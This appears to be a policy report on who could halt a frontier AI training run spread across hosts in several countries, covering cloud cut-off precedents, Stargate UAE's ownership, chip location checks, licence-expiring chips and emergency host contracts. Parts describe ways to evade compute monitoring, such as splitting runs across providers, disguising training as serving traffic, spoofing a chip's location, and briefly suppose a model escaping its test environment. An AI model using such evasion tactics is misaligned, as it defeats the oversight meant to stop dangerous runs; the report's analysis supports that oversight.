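On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and seven weeks later, on September 25, it announced that it had disabled some of the services it provided to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft reviewed its own business records but not the customer's data, which it had promised to keep private. A host investigating a training run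 would probably face the same restriction.

Seven weeks gave the customer enough time to prepare. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon instead. The unit may therefore have lost none of its recordings when Microsoft cut off the service.

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had switched to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It remains unclear who decided to close the account, and whether Microsoft or the court's staff closed it.

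Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on July 22, 2025, four days after the European Union sanctioned the company. Nayara said the suspension came without warning and shut it out of its own data. It turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for email and asked the Delhi High Court to intervene. Microsoft restored the services about eight days after the suspension, before the court had ruled. Nayara complained that an American company had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer in India, where those sanctions have no legal force.

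| Case | Who decided | Who acted | Notice | Speed | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Commerce Department | Anthropic, then AWS and other resellers | 90 minutes by phone, then a formal order | Under five hours from the order | Negotiated for 18 days |
| Parler, 2021 | Amazon | Amazon | About a day, after weeks of complaints | On schedule | Found a new host in five weeks |
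| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Seven weeks of publicity | Seven weeks from the first report | Reportedly moved its data early |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Disputed | Disputed | Not public | Not public | Switched to Proton |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Microsoft | None, according to Nayara | Four days from the sanctions | Used an Indian provider, then got Microsoft back |

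### How far these cases apply to a training run

Cutting off access seems to have been quick in the cases where the timing is public, and most of the delay came from deciding to do it. If the developer in the four-site run were willing to obey, there is little reason to think it would need longer than Anthropic did. It might need less time, because it could cancel its own jobs at every site without help from AWS or anyone else.

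A single host could close the developer's account within a day, as Amazon did with Parler, or within minutes if it gave no notice. Parler's experience suggests that finding a replacement takes much longer when many suppliers refuse at once.

None of these hosts refused to act. Microsoft and Amazon either made the decision themselves or, in June, did what a supplier asked. The developer also complied, after resisting for a few hours. The hosts had fairly little money at stake compared with SpaceX in its deal with Anthropic. So the cases don't show how long it would take to overcome a host or developer that was determined to continue.

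A shutdown is also much easier to confirm for a finished model than for a training run. Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 had stopped responding, and resellers posted notices within hours. A training run has no such users, so outsiders would have to rely on the host's report or a meter reading.

### Training runs stopped for safety or legal reasons

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of a developer or host stopping a training run for safety or legal reasons. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because developers often end jobs over bugs or disappointing results and rarely have to explain why. To outsiders, a run halted because of a worrying test result would look like a delayed release.

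The closest legal precedents are from 2024 and concern training data. In June, Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. In August, the regulator took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train the Grok models, and within days X agreed to suspend its use of the disputed data. Neither company had to shut down any chips. A developer under such a restriction can keep training on its other data, and the regulator has to find out from the developer whether the disputed posts are still being used.

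## When the site is in another country

American companies made most of the recorded cut-offs, and they could do so abroad because they ran the machines there. In June 2026, AWS withdrew Anthropic's models from its Swedish data centers with no reported involvement by Sweden. At Site D, the Gulf site in the hypothetical four-site run, stopping the run might instead depend on the local partner that runs the building.

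### What each government can reach

The host state is the country where the data center stands. Its police can enter the building, detain the staff and seize the chips. It also regulates the utility and the network carriers, and it can usually find someone who knows where the breakers are. It can do all this without the developer's passwords. But it may not know whose job is running on which machines, and without the developer's help it can normally manage only a hard stop.

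The home state is the country where the developer has its headquarters, which for most frontier developers is the United States. It can give orders to the company and its executives and restrict what the company exports. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes the two main legal tools. The Treasury Department can make it unlawful for American firms to do business with a named person or company. The Commerce Department can bar the supply of American technology based on destination, end use, or type of user, including nationality.

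These tools work at different speeds. An order to a willing developer can end a job within hours. Export restrictions mostly affect future deliveries. Installed chips keep working, and a 100-day run would probably finish before a shortage of spare parts slowed it much.

### Who owns and runs Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster being built in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI's use, is probably the best-documented example of a frontier developer relying on a foreign partner's site. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Abu Dhabi company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies.

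Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025), and its subsidiary Khazna is developing them, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The public announcements don't name the landowner.

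G42 probably owns the chips too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user.

American companies are supposed to run the cluster. The partners' joint announcement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), names OpenAI and Oracle as its operators, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that American companies would operate the campus's data centers. This probably means that they will run the machines and cloud software, while G42's staff look after the building. G42 (2025) announced that its security system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips. The system includes staff screening and G42's controls on who may enter the site or log in.

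Even if OpenAI and Oracle can access every GPU remotely, they may not be able to access the building's equipment. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42's Emirati data centers keep their computing systems physically separate from systems such as cooling and security cameras. The separation protects the chips from hackers. If Stargate UAE has the same design, someone logged in to the computing systems also couldn't stop a run by turning off the cooling.

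| Party | What it could do to a run at Stargate UAE | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cancel its own job from anywhere | A cut network link or a blocked login |
| Oracle | Take back the machines through its cloud software | The same |
| G42 and Khazna | Lock out users, or switch off racks or the whole building | Their contracts, and the cost of angering their American partners |
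| Emirati authorities | Order G42 to act, send in police, or cut grid power | Backup power, but only if G42 resisted |
| US government | Order OpenAI and Oracle to stop, or block future chips | Having nobody on site with its own access to the breakers |

The table assumes that OpenAI would train models there, which is uncertain. The joint announcement emphasizes answering users in the region quickly, which is inference rather than training. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to open around December 2026 with 200 megawatts of computing, equivalent to about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This is a projection, since Epoch's latest detailed satellite image is a year old. A frontier run could use a cluster of that size.

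### The conditions on the chips

US officials have attached conditions to these chips in stages. In November 2025 they let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Site D's quarter of a 100,000-GPU run would be 25,000 GPUs, so this one approval would have been enough to equip it. The first batch had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

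The United States greatly loosened its chip export rules for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, import advanced AI chips without a license. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same permission until April 6, 2027, unless the Commerce Department announces otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users still apply to everyone.

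Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) criticizes the rule for giving away American control over computing. It argues that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, and that limits on Chinese companies' remote access disappeared along with the licenses that contained them. This is a strong criticism of the rule as a safeguard against smuggling and misuse, but it probably understates the leverage the 2027 expiry gives Washington over G42.

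That leverage is of little use against a training run, because the rule does not require G42 to switch off chips it already has. A 100-day run that began in early December 2026 would end in mid-March, three weeks before the permission expires. The US government has also limited its own freedom to use the threat. After a meeting in March, the State Department called American chip commitments "ironclad", provided the UAE could show it was meeting the security terms. The department's note, which appears in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, also records the UAE's wish to preserve its "sovereign decision-making".

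The expiry is already affecting who might own G42. Its executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 did not comment on the talks. A sale would give US officials an American owner to send orders to, but the data center staff would still live and work under Emirati law.

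G42 has also offered to let Washington monitor American chips through a system it is developing, which it calls a common operating picture. The system is meant to show continuously where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. If it works as described, it could help confirm that a run had stopped, which is otherwise hard to do from abroad. But G42 would run the system, and the company's published plans describe monitoring without mentioning remote shutdown.

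### When the two governments disagree

The United States and the UAE could easily stop a run at a site in the UAE if both wanted to. The UAE could also stop it alone by shutting off the chips, even if the United States protested.

A stop is hardest when only Washington wants it. Washington would order OpenAI and Oracle to act. If OpenAI complied, it could end the job before anyone in Abu Dhabi noticed, leaving G42 with idle chips and possibly a stored copy of the unfinished model, which it could not easily train further without OpenAI's help. If OpenAI refused, Washington could turn to Oracle. If Oracle also refused, or the site had cut its links to both companies, Washington would have only diplomacy left.

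One proposed solution is a "data embassy", an agreement that puts data or machines in one country under another country's law. Estonia signed one with Luxembourg in 2017 to protect copies of its government records. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, commentators had suggested data embassies for Gulf data centers, but it was not known whether US officials had adopted the idea. G42 markets a version for governments that want their own law to apply to systems hosted abroad.

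A data embassy would settle which government had the right to order a stop, but it wouldn't put American staff on site to cut the power. It could also make a stop harder if the agreement kept local police out, as Estonia's is meant to, because the host state would give up its legal right to enter the building.

Emirati officials are now likely to spread the rest of the campus across the country because of the war with Iran, whose armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in April 2026. They have also considered putting some facilities underground and adding backup power. These are sensible defenses against drones, but they would make the sites harder to shut down without G42's cooperation.

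### Europe's objection to a remote switch

Many European officials see the ability to stop a run from an American headquarters as a danger, even though it looks like a safety feature in an emergency. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in June 2026, when she presented the European Commission's technology sovereignty package, that one aim was to ensure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

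They have reasons to worry. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the International Criminal Court had decided to disconnect its own prosecutor. Microsoft later said this was inaccurate, after reports that the company had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. Chavez also notes that a provider can act without any government order, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of Starlink satellite internet.

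The main proposal in the Commission's package, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require a supply chain under full control and free of interference from non-EU countries. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, which might mean replacing an American provider. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposal.

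American companies have responded with promises. Microsoft has committed to European oversight of its European operations and promised to go to court against any order to suspend them. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop serving customers.

AWS went further and built a separate cloud, the European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with its first data centers in Brandenburg, Germany. EU residents operate it, and AWS plans to restrict those jobs to EU citizens. It has its own account and billing systems. AWS designed it to keep running if it loses all connection to the rest of the world, and its European staff have their own copy of the source code needed to maintain it.

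Each promise makes a stop from headquarters harder in a different way.

| Promise | Effect on a stop from headquarters | What headquarters could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Local operators (AWS) | An engineer in Seattle can't simply send the command | Instruct the European managers, or replace them |
| Running while disconnected (AWS) | Cutting the links to the United States leaves the machines working | Withhold updates and new hardware |
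| Going to court (Microsoft) | The stop may wait while judges consider it | Comply if the court case fails |
| A reserve copy of the code (Microsoft) | A partner could keep services running after Microsoft withdrew | Refuse to help the partner, whose staff may not know the system well |
| Encryption keys that only the customer holds | Headquarters can't read stored data, including checkpoints | Switch off the machines anyway, if it still controls them |

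Chavez argues that none of this can prevent a cutoff, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. The promises can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give a European partner grounds to challenge it. Even a European-owned cloud may depend on American chips, software and updates, which Washington can restrict. The argument is convincing for a service that has to last for years, but a training run needs only a few more months, so the delay could decide whether it finishes.

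### Who could stop a run in Brandenburg

A sovereign cloud limits what the provider and its government can do, but a developer that rents machines there can still cancel its own job. Those limits matter only if the developer refuses to stop the run.

Amazon's headquarters would then have to persuade its European managers. Under German company law, the owner of a limited company can normally instruct and dismiss its managing directors, but the managers could object that an instruction broke European law. An EU regulation from 1996 already forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and lawmakers could pass a similar rule for computing.

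German authorities could physically enter the building, but they may not have clear legal grounds to do so. The EU AI Act probably doesn't let the Commission stop a model in training. German police law gives police a general power to act against a concrete danger to public safety, which might cover a system that was attacking hospitals. That power would be much harder to apply to a run that had not hurt anyone.

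The German state can take control of foreign-owned property when a statute allows it. In 2022 it used an energy security law to put Rosneft's German subsidiaries, including a majority share of a refinery in Brandenburg, under the control of a federal agency. No equivalent law covers AI training, so a sovereign cloud could weaken the United States' ability to stop a run before Europe has developed its own.

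European governments still have good reason to want protection for public services. A foreign government that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a hospital's records system. The cut-offs on record were over sanctions, contracts, surveillance and export controls, and none of them stopped a runaway model.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to. The proposed act concerns services that government agencies buy, which don't include a private developer's training run. European lawmakers could protect courts and hospitals from foreign orders while requiring the operators of very large training clusters to obey shutdown orders from a European authority.

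Chavez proposes instead that Washington cut off an ally only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. Washington would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, but it could act faster in a true emergency. Essential public services would keep running. These rules would reassure allies, but a dangerous model in training isn't among the listed reasons. "A serious security breach" might cover a model that had escaped from its test environment, but probably not one that had only shown a dangerous ability in a test.

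### Head offices that lost control

Two disputes in the chip industry show that a head office can have the legal right to give an order and still fail to get it carried out. Neither dispute involved AI training, so they are only analogies.

Arm, the British chip designer, sold 51% of its Chinese business to a group of investors in 2018. In June 2020 the board of the venture, Arm China, voted 7 to 1 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu was able to stay because he held the company's official seal and was its registered legal representative, and in China those largely determine who can act for a company. The shareholders regained control only in April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered new leaders.

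The equivalent at a data center would be a local manager who refused to leave or obey the owners. It would again be up to the host state's officials to settle the dispute, perhaps slowly. The cases differ in two ways. Wu's business was licensing chip designs, and he could keep running it from his office, whereas a site manager who broke with the developer would have the chips but not the passwords to the training software. Arm was also only a minority owner. A developer that rents from a host has even less power over it than Arm had, but an operator like AWS has much more, because it owns its subsidiary outright.

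Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, is a closer match because governments took opposite sides. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, fearing that know-how and production would leave Europe. Within days, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged about 70% of the company's products.

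The Chinese unit then told its employees to follow local management and ignore instructions from the Netherlands. The head office stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, and the unit looked for Chinese suppliers. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, but the company remained split. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

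The Dutch side had a government order and a court ruling, but could enforce neither in Nexperia's factory in Dongguan. Its best means of pressure was to withhold supplies, as Washington's would be at Site D. But a factory can buy wafers elsewhere, while nobody else can supply the gradients that a site in a synchronous run needs. A site in a decoupled run is more like Nexperia's factory, because it can keep training alone for a while.

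### A state that switched off computing at home

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the largest known case of a government shutting down computing on its own territory. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialized machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's cabinet announced a crackdown, and provincial governments carried it out over the following weeks. On June 18, Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within two days.

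The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the computing power used for Bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May 2021 to zero in July. The worldwide total fell by 38% in June, but part of it soon recovered as miners moved their machines. By the end of August, the United States had about 35% of the total and Kazakhstan had 18%.

The shutdown was less complete than it first appeared. Cambridge's figure for China rose back to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022, about half the share before the ban. Its researchers locate miners by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise by routing their traffic through other countries. The researchers thought many Chinese miners had probably kept working in secret during the summer, so the real share in July was presumably well above zero. In late 2025, Hashrate Index, a mining data service, still put China's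 share at about 14%.

A host state that controls the power companies can therefore shut down much of an industry within two months, but some operators will hide and others will leave. AI training would be easier to stop in one respect, because a frontier training cluster would be hard to hide and would probably take months to move to another country. Cryptocurrency mining machines are small and work independently, so an owner can truck a few hundred to another province or hide them in a warehouse.

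In another respect, the comparison is too optimistic. Chinese officials wanted the miners gone, whereas Emirati officials have made their AI campus central to their plans for an economy less dependent on oil, and the national security adviser controls the company building it. Emirati officials could stop a run there faster than anyone else, but a foreign government would first have to persuade them to do it.

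## Proposals for a reliable stop, and the objections

A government can shut down computing on its own territory, but stopping a run at four sites in two countries requires several hosts and governments to agree to it in the same week. Researchers, lawmakers and one chipmaker have proposed ways to rely less on that agreement. Some proposals would only tell officials where the chips are and who is using them, while others would let someone outside the data center stop the chips.

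### What is technically ready

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) has the most systematic list of tools. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. They grade each tool "high" if it faces no technological hurdles, "medium" if it still needs significant work, and "low" if it lacks even a working prototype. They call the grades preliminary.

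| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | What it would take in the four-site run |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting use at the data center, for example with switches on the chips | High | Each host's staff, or a government that can command them |
| Inspecting data centers, periodically or continuously | High | Permission to enter all four sites |
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | The sellers' records |
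| Concentrating AI chips in declared data centers | Medium | Probably little, since frontier chips already sit in large sites |
| Tracking chips' location through secure hardware | Low | Chips that can prove where they are |
| Controlling use through the chips' hardware | Low | Chips designed for it |
| Controlling use through software | Low | Code that the developer can't get around |

Barnett and colleagues also judge that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the systems are confined to data centers. They are unsure that anyone could shut down a system that had spread to personal computers. A half-trained model is the easier case, because nobody can usefully continue a frontier run on personal computers.

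This engineering judgment assumes that the authorities know which buildings to go to, can get inside, and have someone with them who knows how to disable the generators before opening the main breaker. Barnett and colleagues write mainly for governments that want a coordinated halt, so they say little about a host that refuses or two governments that disagree. Their judgment is probably right if all four hosts are willing, though even willing people can need more than an hour, as they did in the Strasbourg fire. If one host in the Gulf is unwilling, a US official can learn almost nothing from a high grade for restrictions at the data center, because someone else controls those restrictions.

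The low grade for software is also a problem, because canceling the job is the most precise way to stop a run. When the developer refuses to stop, the only tools with high grades are physical.

### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

One way to stop a run without the developer's cooperation is to give its hosts a formal role. In 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies renting out computing power could secure AI systems, keep records for regulators, verify what their customers do and, in some cases, enforce the rules.

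*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what a provider can see without reading the customer's code or data. The provider knows how many machines a job uses, what type they are, and how long it uses them. To maintain the equipment, it also measures traffic between the machines, traffic in and out of the cluster, and electricity use. Heim's group thought chips could eventually confirm facts about the code and data without revealing them, but that building this into the hardware would take two to four years.

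The proposal has a large gap because Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly train on their own chips, which makes the gatekeeper and the developer the same company. A separate host may also prefer to leave the decision to others, as Amazon did when it had doubts about Fable 5. A legal duty would probably change that behavior more than a voluntary role would.

Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was not moving fast enough. The US government has since taken a step in that direction, though for a different reason. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported a new interim rule in November, which targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), a data center abroad needs a US license if it supplies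 companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 2,500 Nvidia H100 chips.

To follow the rule, a host has to find out who its large customers are and where they are based. Hosts therefore collect the records officials would need to control a run by anyone else, though the rule doesn't give officials that power. Faisal also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds, the specialist companies that rent out AI chips, for lists of their customers before it allocates any GPUs. If that is right, Nvidia may soon know more than any government about who rents computing from whom.

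### Splitting a run so that no host sees all of it

Regulators usually define a frontier run by the total computing it uses. A developer could stay under the limit by dividing the run among accounts or providers, a tactic known as compute structuring. The name comes from banking, where criminals split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting requirement. Seferis and Fist describe three ways to do it:

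- Run the pieces one after another. Each provider takes a partly trained model, trains it further for a while and passes it on.
- Run the pieces at the same time. Each provider hosts a copy of the model, and the copies exchange updates.
- Disguise the job, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like serving users.

Their method for detecting it has four steps:

1. Each provider records a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training.
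2. The provider, or a regulator who receives its reports, adds up the flagged jobs that one customer ran in sequence.
3. It does the same for jobs that ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. If a combined total or speed is above the limit, someone inspects.

The first step has to look at jobs far below the legal limit, or there would be nothing to add up. For a limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10^24. To stay below that, a developer would have to split the run into more than 100 pieces. Disguising the run with fake activity doesn't help much either, because that can only add to the computing the provider measures.

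The data exchange would also be hard to hide. A site in a decoupled run of a 2-trillion-parameter model needs to send about 270 gigabits per second, or nearly 3 petabytes a day, to other clusters in a regular pattern. Even the original DiLoCo, which sends the whole model only every 500 steps, would generate about 13 gigabits per second. The method fails only if the pieces hardly communicate at all. That could happen if developers learned to train parts of a model separately and merge them at the end, which nobody has publicly shown to work at the frontier.

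The method depends on knowing who the customer is, so a developer that rented through four shell companies would escape unless the providers found the common owner. Providers would also have to share reports with each other or a regulator, and in the four-site run one of them is a rival and another is in the Gulf. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) adds that the defense fails if customers can make training look like something else to the host. It also notes a physical limit on this disguise, since learning from a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as just reading it, and a host can measure the energy used.

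False alarms might be a bigger problem than Seferis and Fist think. They propose a speed limit under which training a frontier model would take at least three or four years. For a training run of 10^26 operations, the limit would be about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at full speed. They assume that needless inspections would be little burden because only a handful of companies can afford frontier training, but far more companies rent 1,000 GPUs.

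*The Closing Window* (2026) lists fallbacks in case developers become able to train dangerous models across many small clusters. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, or start monitoring smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though skilled developers might hide it, or give the job to intelligence agencies.

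Most of this is about a developer that hides. The developer in the four-site run isn't hiding, but its hosts can't see the whole run either. If the run uses 10^26 operations, each host sees a quarter of that, and a rule applied to each host separately would never be triggered. Anyone trying to stop the run would need the combined record just to know that there were four hosts to call.

### How a chip shows where it is

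A combined record is only useful if the chips are where the records put them. GPS is a poor way to check, because people can fake its signals, which also often fail to get through data center walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The favored method measures how long a chip takes to answer:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
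2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and notes the time that has passed.
4. Light in fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip puts the chip at most 100 kilometers away.
5. Several landmarks repeat the test, and the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.

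If a landmark in Abu Dhabi got a correct answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 200 kilometers. A chip in Shanghai, about 6,400 kilometers away, would need at least 64 milliseconds to answer. A cheat can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer than it is.

Fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and a firmware update would probably be enough to prepare the chips, according to AI Frontiers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports making such checks mandatory, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from CSET of about 20 miles at best. Either would be enough to tell one country from another in most places, but not to distinguish between SpaceX's campuses around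 Memphis, some of which are little more than 10 miles apart.

The secret key is the weak part, because someone with physical access to a chip might extract it and put it in a computer near the landmark, which would then answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by small quirks of its hardware instead. Their method identified the right GPU up to 100% of the time, but only in small tests.

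Someone trying to stop a run can use a location check to learn which government to call, but not which building the chip is in or whose job it is running.

### Chip-location rules in December 2026

Barnett and colleagues' low grade for location tracking is somewhat out of date. Nvidia launched an optional tracking service called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs will have to use the service, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Operators can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when the US Commerce Department audits them.

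More than 100,000 GPUs already use it. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that declines. Voltgrid News also reports that the signed self-reporting behind it works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location. So the prototype that Barnett and colleagues thought was missing now exists, but nobody has shown that it works against an owner who tries to cheat.

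In the four-site run, the requirement might apply to the partner at Site D, if Nvidia counts it as a neocloud. It would not apply to Site B, because its host is American.

Congress may go further. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might include in the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that passed a House committee in March. It would make the Commerce Department require some security mechanism for exported chips within a year of enactment, but the department could choose periodic audits over location checks. Rehman, who has no legal background, makes the good practical objection that the text doesn't call for surprise inspections,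 so an owner could move chips before the auditors came.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not commented on this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points to working prototypes on H100 chips and to the temperature and power readings that chips already send out. It calls the industry's demand for global-scale testing first a catch-22, because the industry opposes the deployment that would provide the test.

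### Chips that stop unless someone renews their license

A license that expires goes beyond a location check, because it could actually end a run. In 2024, researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security described versions of this idea, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a tamper-resistant module into each chip, with a counter and a key for checking signatures.
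2. A licensing body, perhaps a government agency, signs a license for that particular chip. It covers a fixed amount of time or computing.
3. The module checks the signature and counts down as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows to a crawl or stops.
5. The owner installs a new license to continue. To stop a run, the licensing body doesn't issue one.

Nobody has to enter the building or send the chip a command, so the method would work at Site D even if the partner cut every cable. With a license, the run ends unless someone agrees to let it go on, which reverses this report's usual problem of a run that continues unless someone manages to act.

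The delay depends on the length of the license. If all the licenses at a site last a week and expire together, a refusal to renew takes effect within seven days, or 7% of a 100-day run. If they expire at scattered times, a site with 25,000 chips loses about 3,600 a day, and an elastic run could continue on fewer and fewer chips until the last licenses expire. Daily licenses would shorten the delay, but then a one-day failure at the licensing office could shut down every AI data center in the world.

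No large AI chip on the market is known to work this way, and chips already installed would lack the module. Foster has pursued a related idea since at least 2025, when he told Reuters that he wanted rules to keep chips from booting without a proper license under export controls. Newsroom America reports that he now plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a license to operate and have to show it before connecting.

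*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder control, in which chips limit how many other chips they will connect to. This would hinder ordinary synchronous training but do less against decoupled training, which could probably work with smaller clusters joined by slow links.

### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia responded to proposals for remote switches in exported chips with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Its main reason, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), was that such a switch would give hackers a way into the chip. Nvidia's GPUs also run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and cars, so a flaw could cause harm outside AI labs. When Nvidia launched its location service four months later, it again stressed that there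 was no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill doesn't ask for one. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also defers more invasive controls, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. That answers the objection for location checks. Breaking into a location service would reveal where some chips are but wouldn't turn any off.

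The objection is much stronger against licenses, because their purpose is to make chips stop. Supporters can reply that Nvidia's complaint was about secret backdoors, and that a licensing mechanism need not be secret, since outside experts could examine its design. They can also say that Nvidia's chips already accept only firmware the company has signed, so the theft of its signing key would already be a disaster. But an attacker could stop the chips without stealing the licensing key, by keeping the licensing body offline until the current licenses ran out.

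A license would also be a political problem for the seller. China's internet regulator accused Nvidia in 2025 of hiding a remote switch in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. European officials already worry about an American off switch in their cloud services. If American chips came with one, many buyers would look elsewhere, and over time Washington would lose the control it was trying to gain. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, but it is still a good one.

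### What to agree with every host beforehand

Some of the most useful measures need no new technology. A developer could put the same emergency clause in its contracts with all its hosts, and a regulator could require it to. None of the terms that hosts and developers have disclosed includes such a clause. It would have to settle at least the following:

| Term | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who may call a stop, and on what evidence | A host with a vague suspicion will otherwise wait for someone else to decide |
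| A named person at each site, with a deputy for every shift | The staff have to recognize the caller and know which machines to stop |
| The order of actions | If a carrier cuts a site's links first, the developer can no longer cancel the job there |
| No replacement capacity | A displaced run can otherwise move to another host that signed the same clause |
| Payment and liability | The host needs protection from damages, and the developer from paying rent on idle machines |
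| Custody of the checkpoints | Every site may hold a full copy of the model |
| Conditions for restarting, and who decides | The US government took 18 days to let Fable 5 return |

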